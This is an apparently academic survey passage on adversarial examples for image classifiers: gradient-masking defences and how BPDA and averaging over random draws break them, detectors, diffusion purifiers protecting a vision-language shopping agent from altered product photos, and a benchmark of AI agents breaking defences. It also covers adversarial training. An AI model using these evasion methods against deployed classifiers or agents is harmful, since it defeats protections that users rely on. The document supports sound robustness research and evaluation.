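Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen. They also describe three kinds of masking and a way to attack each.

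**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output, and backpropagation returns zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth substitute that returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses the gradient at 0.6 for the pixel at 0.62. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the substitute in both passes worked much worse or failed entirely, because the attack then targeted a different classifier.

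**Stochastic gradients** arise when the defence makes random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. Attackers get around this by averaging gradients over many random draws, called expectation over transformation, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. One defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. When the attack averaged ten gradients at every step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

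**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that run a long loop before classifying, often to replace the input with a similar, "cleaner" image. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each has a slope of 2, it is about 10³⁰. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z. The gradient calculation then no longer includes the loop.

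Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce, was only partly broken. The attackers found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search for the closest image would return these unchanged, but the actual search altered them enough to make the attack fail. BPDA then fooled the classifier on 45% of the digits, leaving 55% accuracy.

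The table shows four of the other defences. The ImageNet attacks aimed at random targets, and all the others at any wrong label.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Data | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
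| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards likelier ones | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed attacking a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted the attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten of ten trials.

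The two defences that did not mask their gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding was a response to the linear explanation of adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers hoped that a network given these rows would respond less linearly to small changes in the pixels.

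An attacker cannot take gradient steps through a row of zeros and ones, so the designers built an attack that worked on the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a network that used only the encoding was 50% accurate under this attack. Also training the network on examples from the attack raised that accuracy to 80%.

In their own paper, adversarial examples made on a different network, which used no encoding, reduced the accuracy to 67%. This suggested that something was wrong, because an attacker who had never seen the defended network had reduced its accuracy more than one with full access to it.

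Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, replacing each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass to give it a slope. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%, and was only 1% even at half the perturbation budget. With the extra training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

Adversarial training alone, without the encoding, gives close to 50% accuracy at this budget, so adding the encoding made the trained network less robust. The network had learned to resist the designers' weak attack but not a stronger one.

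### Warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, as with thermometer encoding. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more.
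- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The last check needs an iterated attack, because FGSM can overshoot at larger budgets even on an undefended network.

A defence can pass all five checks and still be weak, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case. Some defences, such as the networks with dummy classes on which AutoAttack gave misleading results, defeat an attack without hiding any gradient.

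### Detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them

Some defences look for signs of tampering and reject altered images instead of trying to label them correctly. Detection would be easier than correct labelling if adversarial examples had some property that natural images lack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them, in both white-box and black-box settings. They chose a suitable loss for each detector. In the simplest form, the attacker adds the detector's output to the loss and uses gradient descent to search for an image that fools the classifier and that the detector classifies as normal. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties the detectors relied on were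 specific to particular attacks, not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

One of the nine methods from ICLR 2018 was also a detector, which measured how an image's distances to its neighbours were distributed. Its designers had tried to evade it and failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without targeting it, by making adversarial examples that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence.

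A 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences of various kinds. Most of the designers knew by then that they should try adaptive attacks and had tried some, but those attacks were too weak.

### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both tried to clean an image before classifying it. Newer purifiers do this with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The purifier adds enough random noise to the input to overwhelm the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. This combines two of the features that masked gradients in the defences broken in 2018, randomness and a long computation. Classifiers protected this way have already proved less robust to adaptive attacks than their designers first reported.

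Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers in front of a shopping agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent reads a web page with five products and picks the one it was asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change, so that the agent picks it. An attacker unaware of the defence computes the perturbation on the undefended model, while one who knows the defence computes it through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG compression and an average over two random draws per step for the purifiers.

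| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion, one noise level for the whole page | 85.0% | 50.8% | 4.0 points |
| Diffusion, extra noise where the model attends most | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| The same, with more noise elsewhere too | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

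When the attacker knew the defence, JPEG compression lost most of its protective effect and the main purifier lost about a third. These figures come from only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the 57.5% figure runs from 45% to 70%.

The purifiers' results are also upper bounds on their robustness, as Lin and colleagues point out, because gradients pass poorly through the denoiser and the fresh noise. The attack used only two random draws per step, whereas Athalye and colleagues averaged ten against a simpler random defence, and AutoAttack's version for random defences averages 20. The purifier with the most noise looks the most robust, but its gradients are also the hardest to estimate, so its 80.8% could reflect either real robustness or a weakened attack.

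An attacker who does not know the exact defence can still prepare for a range of possible defences. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A differentiable version of JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 70.6% against perturbations built to survive qualities of 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the team added one perturbation built for qualities of 10 to 95.

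### Test-time defences for CLIP

Retraining CLIP to resist attacks takes a lot of compute and often lowers its accuracy on clean images. Test-time defences leave most of the model unchanged and try to repair each input image. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that combines a detector with a repair step.

One defence first measures how an attack shifts the signals inside one layer of CLIP's image encoder, averaged over 1,000 images. It then edits that layer's weights so that a similar shift produces a strong response in a direction that clean images hardly use. If a new image's response exceeds a threshold, the defence alters the image by up to 4/255. Two gradient steps move the image's internal representation away from its starting point, and a third moves it towards those of clean images.

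The defence raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 39.6%. The perturbation budget of 1/255 is a quarter of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own defence. The adaptive attack maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(response − threshold, 0)

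The second term penalises an image only while the detector would flag it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Without the defence, same attack | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

At β = 0.1 the attack cut the defence's robust accuracy by almost a third. At β = 1 the penalty dominated the loss and the attack became weaker, even against the undefended model, so testing only β = 1 would have given a robust accuracy of 34.7%.

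The true accuracy is probably below 27.2%. Different values of β may fool different images, and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds can only lower the accuracy. The loss also uses the model's output before the repair step, so the attack doesn't optimize the perturbation to survive the repair. The obvious next step would be to try BPDA, or averaging if the repair starts from a random point.

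### Misleading an attacker who sees only the scores

Adaptive attacks also work without access to the model's weights. Many black-box attacks change the image at random and keep a change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the others in the model's output scores. A defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) alters the scores to mislead this search without changing the predicted label.

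The defence's first version divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. With τ = 8, a true lead of 5 appears as 3 and a true lead of 3 appears as 5, so an attacker who lowers the lead from 5 to 3 appears to have raised it. An attacker who knows this can keep the changes that appear to raise the lead. In the second version, the apparent lead rises with the true lead over some stretches and falls over others, so neither keeping the changes that appear to lower it nor keeping those that appear to raise it works throughout.

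Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat the second version with an attack that alternates between trying to reduce the visible lead and trying to increase it, switching whenever it makes no progress for a set number of attempts. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. They propose a replacement defence whose scores jump between two branches, so that the attacker cannot tell which direction is right.

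These methods leave every image's label unchanged, so they remove no adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence makes no difference to an attacker who uses only the predicted label.

### Can AI agents break defences?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert, and there are far more defences than experts willing to test them. Breaking a single defence is rarely publishable, so attack papers tend to report breaks of eight or ten at a time.

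AutoAdvExBench measures whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial examples. The agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. A program can check the result simply by running the defended model on the images.

Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark by searching more than 600,000 papers and picking out 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

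In March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not help much, so it seems to have been harder to make an attack work in untidy research code than to find the idea for it. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do now.

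The benchmark is an imperfect measure of skill because attacks that use no gradients can break some of the defences without any analysis of how they work. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking one of their implementations does not prove that the defence fails in its best form, since they may have chosen poor settings.

### What a credible evaluation contains

These papers give largely the same advice. Athalye and colleagues first ask designers to make a testable claim, such as "90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access". Designers should also publish their code and a trained model. They should not limit the attacker's computing time, because making each attack ten times slower does not make the network more robust.

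The designers must then test the defence with an adaptive attack, which they build only after fixing every detail of the defence. If they change the defence in response to the attack, they need a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test set in machine learning, which loses its value once it has influenced the design.

Testers should count an image as misclassified if any of the attacks they try succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 30%.

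Other checks show whether the attack itself is working:

- Carlini and Wagner's transfer test, which broke defensive distillation, works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.
- Lin and colleagues run the attack for three times as many steps to see whether it has converged, and check that accuracy does not rise with the budget.
- They also compare each purifier with simple measures, such as JPEG compression, that cost about the same clean accuracy. A complicated defence that does no better than these has little to recommend it.

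An evaluation can follow all of this advice and still be wrong, because its result depends on how well the adaptive attack is designed. The designers of thermometer encoding built an attack for their own defence, but it overestimated the defence's accuracy under attack by 50 percentage points. The measured ImageNet accuracy of the 2026 defence for CLIP ranged from 27.2% to 39.6%, depending on one constant in the attack. The people who usually run these tests also have a reason to hope that the attack fails, and they may stop looking for a stronger one when it does.

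A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, no matter who designed the attack, whereas a failed one may show only that the attacker lacked skill or effort. Fixed tests such as AutoAttack depend less on the tester, but they are not tailored to the particular defence. Short of a proof, the best evidence for a defence is therefore that many independent groups have tried and failed to break it over several years. For example, in 2018 Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the robust accuracy reported for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and in 2020 AutoAttack lowered the figure by only three points.

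## Adversarial training: the defence that has held up best, and what it costs

Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against a network's current weights throughout training and adjusts the weights so that the network labels those examples correctly. FGSM made this practical in 2014 because it needs only one extra gradient computation per image.

### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with a mixture of two:

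α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version, with the same correct label. They set α to 0.5 as a first guess and never tuned it. If the loss is 0.1 on a clean image and 2.3 on the altered one, the combined loss is 1.2, and 1.15 of that comes from the altered image.

For logistic regression, FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Training on FGSM examples alone therefore minimises

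log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This discourages large weights, as an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁ would. But unlike an ordinary penalty, its effect fades once an image's margin is well above ε‖w‖₁. This difference mattered on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ordinary penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training images.

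Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean digits. Training with random noise of the same size did almost nothing, leaving FGSM error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This fits the linear explanation, since random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

The trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified. The 17.9% error rate was measured against FGSM, the attack used in training, and stronger attacks later showed that it was weak evidence of robustness in general.

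### Why the protection did not last

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples and, surprisingly, it became more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. It labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly, and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about the label, and a single step produces patterns regular enough for a network to learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on altered ones. They advised against testing robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the correct label.

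*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its experiments produced label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. The paper also compares the gradients of the loss at clean and altered images. For some small values of ε, these gradients pointed in slightly opposite directions, so a step that should have raised the loss could lower it. On this account, label leaking can occur in any network trained on one-step examples.

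Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017. A network can achieve a low loss on its own FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by bending the loss close to each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Suppose that darkening a pixel by eight steps would raise the loss by 3, while brightening it by eight would raise it by 0.1. If the loss at the original image slopes gently upwards towards brightening, FGSM brightens the pixel and misses the larger increase. The training loss is low, but the damaging perturbation still exists. This is gradient masking, and here it arises from training rather than by design.

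Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the training examples using other networks with fixed weights, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. This helped against transferred examples, but Mądry and colleagues pointed out that PGD with full access still reliably fooled networks trained this way.

They also found that FGSM training works when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. But at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

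### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated in 2017 what adversarial training should achieve. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the worst perturbation δ of each image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. FGSM training fits the same formula but solves the inner problem poorly.

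If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget, is below 0.69, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no permitted perturbation can change the label. PGD training doesn't prove this, because PGD only finds high points of the loss and the true maximum may be higher.

The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, but Danskin's theorem lets the training program ignore this when solving the outer problem. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. The conditions do not hold exactly in practice, because the loss of real networks has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

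For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD from a random start, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights and discard the altered images.

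Each image gets a new random start every time it comes up, so one start per training step is enough. Each step takes eight gradient computations, compared with one for ordinary training and two for FGSM training.

PGD training also needs a larger network. The decision boundary must stay outside the box of permitted perturbations around each image, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. For CIFAR-10, the team used a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with layers ten times the usual width.

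### The original results and later tests

After adversarial training, the wide CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Transferred attacks were much weaker than PGD with full access to the network. Accuracy was 86.0% on PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy and 64.2% on those made on a separately trained robust copy.

AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of the team's CIFAR-10 model to 44.0%. Other researchers have since repeated PGD training on ResNet-18, a much smaller network. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared PGD training with faster methods under identical conditions and without extra data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own defence.

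| PGD training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | not reported |
| ResNet-18, Pan and Yao | 85.4% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-18 with averaged weights, Pan and Yao | 82.4% | 54.3% | 50.5% |

Few defences from 2017 have results that other groups can reproduce this closely against a stronger attack. The last row shows the effect of weight averaging, a small change to the training method that keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. It raised robust accuracy by six points and training time by about 1%, but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

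Testing with PGD alone still exaggerates progress. When Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module that weakens some of the network's internal signals, accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slower than FGSM training, taking 3.5 times as long in Pan and Yao's tests, so researchers kept trying to make one-step FGSM training work. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero during training while its accuracy under FGSM rises. This differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images gradually declines as training continues.

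The simplest repair is a random start, which adds random noise before the FGSM step. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that this could prevent the collapse, as *SORA* (2026) recounts. The attack then measures the gradient at an unpredictable point near the image, so distorting the loss at the image itself no longer defeats the attack. A later version, N-FGSM, uses more noise and leaves out the clipping.

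Gradient alignment addresses the cause more directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. The penalty is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the perturbation budget, a one-step attack is nearly as strong as a multi-step attack.

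Pan and Yao's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show what these repairs achieve. All the networks are ResNet-18.

| Training method | Time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 s | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 5,612 s | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIET, a one-step method from 2025 | 2,605 s | 80.7% | 50.0% |
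| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% |

Plain FGSM training gets 37.3% here instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on a validation set, from before any collapse. Adding a random start did not make training reliable, as robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Gradient alignment was steadier but lost most of the speed advantage, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took longer than PGD training.

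LIET prevents catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training, which suggests that label leaking and catastrophic overfitting are related. It scored within half a point of PGD with averaged weights and took 37% as long.

### Inside a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in robustness by saving the weights every 25 batches. In a network trained with plain FGSM, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). The steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

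The problem did not show up in the ordinary training records. In another run, with weights saved every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed in a useful direction. A three-step PGD test would also have missed the problem, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

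Pan then compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, whose robust accuracy had stayed at 44% to 46%. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights kept the training loss within 7.5% of its original level but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the training loss is almost flat in this direction, training does little to push the weights back once they start to drift. The collapsed network is also no better a solution to the training problem.

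This suggests a repair that takes little compute, replacing the current weights with their running average when robustness starts to fall. Pan's program measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 validation images after every epoch and makes the replacement if accuracy is more than eight points below its best. In one run, this limit led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A limit of ten points delayed the replacement by one epoch, by which time the average had also begun to deteriorate, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

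The repair does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan therefore combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between a network's logits for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without the repair and in none of four with it. With the repair, robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD with averaged weights, and training took about half as long. Four runs are too few to show that the problem has gone, since Pan calculates that the result is consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. One collapsed run also kept a high PGD accuracy on the validation images, so the warning system would have missed it.

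Other papers also describe what the network learns when it collapses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular label whatever else the image shows. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the collapsed network had lost almost all the features it had previously used for more than one class. Both are compatible with Pan's measurements, which describe where the weights go but not why.

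### TRADES

PGD training uses a single loss, computed on the altered images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to separate two kinds of error. A network misclassifies some images before any attack, and others only after an attacker moves them across a nearby decision boundary. For the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, the first kind made up 12.7% of test images and the second 41.5%.

TRADES gives each kind its own term:

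J(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are equal and larger the more they differ. PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the probabilities most, using the network's output rather than the correct label.

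Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 after the attack. The first term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.19. The total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.38 with β = 6, a common setting. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable relative to getting clean images right.

TRADES can also mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes unstable training runs in which the loss became jagged around the images and PGD had trouble finding adversarial examples. Accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed when this happened, so it did not show that robustness had fallen. Talluri notes that the problem depends on the batch size, the learning rate and β. Measuring the robust accuracy of a TRADES model therefore requires a stronger test than the PGD used to train it.

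### Larger networks and generated images

Most of the later gains came with larger networks and more training images. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 60.0% on CIFAR-10 for a 2020 network that used extra data, and 71.1% for one from 2023. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a robust network has to learn the correct label for a region around each one. Researchers therefore train image generators to produce more. According to Pan and Yao, leading models now use hundreds of millions of generated images.

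The quality of these images matters as well as their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study of wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy rose with the size of the network and the dataset, but poor generated images limited the benefit. From these trends, the study projected a limit near 90%, about 15 points above the best model on RobustBench. Part of the error remaining at that limit comes from perturbations that change an image enough to mislead people too, so no classifier should be expected to give those images their original labels.

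Pan and Yao warn that, with enough generated images, some may closely resemble the test images, which would make a model look more robust than it is on new ones. Their own comparison bans extra data for this reason, and none of its networks gets much above 50%. They also used a much smaller network than the leading models do, so their result does not show how much of the difference from those models is due to this bias.

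### The best current results and the loss of clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. As listed in July 2026, the most robust models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after adversarial training by removing small variations in its internal signals. No listed model was newer than 2024.

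| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the most robust model | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Clean accuracy of the same model | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Number of robust models compared | 98 | 30 |
| Mean gap to an ordinary model of matching design | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Mean gap to the best ordinary model | 12.01 points | 17.88 points |

AutoAttack still succeeds on about a fifth of the images that either leading model labels correctly. That is a large improvement on the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, where 20 steps of PGD succeeded on nearly half, but neither model is secure against an attacker who can choose the image.

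A company choosing between the best available models should look at the gap to the best ordinary model, but the gap between matching designs is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. On CIFAR-10, an average loss of 7.59 points means that the robust models make roughly two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

Bunzel compared 55 of the 96 matched CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of a related design, because no one has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design. No ImageNet model needed such a substitute. Among exact matches alone, the CIFAR-10 gap was 7.92 points, so the substitutions had little effect. The comparison may still understate the loss of accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, which the ordinary networks mostly lacked, and the ImageNet figures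 for ordinary networks come from an older training recipe instead of an improved one.

The averages also cover models from several years, and the newer ones do better. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary one, half the average gap. But the gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, robust models averaged 17.5 points below ordinary models of the same design.

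If non-robust features, the patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, help to classify ordinary images, adversarial training should lose some accuracy on those images because it stops a network from relying on these features. Pan and Yao's results show the same trade-off between networks of one size. On CIFAR-100, the method with the highest clean accuracy, 66.8%, had a robust accuracy of 18.8%, while LIET had a clean accuracy of 50.5% and a robust accuracy of 26.6%.

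### A geometric explanation of the ceiling

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of adversarial examples remains in even the most robust networks. They trace it to the size of a network's perceptual manifolds, their name for the sets of images that the network assigns to each class with more than 90% probability. The set for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also a huge number of images that look like noise to a person.

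They sampled each set by adjusting random noise with gradient steps until it qualified, and measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the images along perpendicular directions:

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.4, because one direction dominates. The second measure estimates the dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

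| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| An ordinary network's set for one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The team's main comparison, 3,060 dimensions against about 20, combines the two measures. The difference is very large by either one.

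The team used a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space to illustrate why sets with more dimensions should lie closer to any given image. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which for D = 3,072 is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In their simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The resulting distance of about 7 is still far larger than the average ℓ2 change of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid therefore shows why the distance should shrink as d grows, but it does not explain why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

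If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets should be farther from a random image. The team tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one with no robustness to some of the best on RobustBench, and both held. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most.

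The images also changed. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, even for a network with 43% robust accuracy. For a network with 71%, some of the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable. The sets for these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140.

These results are correlations, so they do not show that the dimension is the cause. The 18 networks also differ in size, training data and training method. The 90% threshold may itself make the set smaller for the robust networks. They typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the correct class on photographs they label correctly, so 90% is an unusually strict requirement for them.

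The high dimension may also be a product of the sampling method. If a network needs only a tiny change to label noise "cat" with high confidence, each search ends almost where it began, and the samples vary in nearly every direction because the starting noise did. The dimension would then be a result of the network's vulnerability and another measure of it. A stronger test would be to train networks specifically to reduce the dimension of these sets, as none of the 18 networks were, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

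## Defences against few-pixel and universal perturbations

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for attacks that slightly change every pixel, with the changes computed separately for each image. An attacker may instead replace a few pixels or add the same pattern to every image. The usual training gives little protection against few-pixel attacks but a good deal against universal patterns.

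### Why an ℓ∞ guarantee says little about ℓ0

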